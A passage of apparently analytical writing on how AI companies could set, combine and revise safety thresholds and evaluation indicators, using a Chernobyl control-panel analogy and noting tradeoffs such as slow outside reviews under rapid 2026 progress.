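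Using more indicators requires more testing and leaves more room for argument when they conflict. A company in a hurry could choose to believe the most convenient one unless it had already said how it would combine them. The people who make the decision also need to see the indicators. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post said that at least two people had worked out in advance how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode. The designers thought a technical fix was too expensive, so the manuals told operators to stay away from the dangerous conditions. But the control panel did not display the number that showed how close they were, which a computer in another building had to calculate.

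Companies will have to revise their thresholds as they learn more. A company that revises a threshold just before its models reach it will look as if it is making excuses, even when its reasons are good. It could reduce that suspicion by setting the rules for revision in advance, including what evidence would justify a change and which outsiders would have to agree. It could also let itself tighten a threshold immediately but loosen one only for models it has not yet begun to train.

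Such rules would keep some mistakes in place. A strict rule might have required Anthropic to keep running its time-consuming tests every three months for another generation of models. Fixed procedures might also be too slow. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration of 2026 compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A six-month outside review would then use up half of the remaining time. Companies may also promise less if they expect to be held to their promises.
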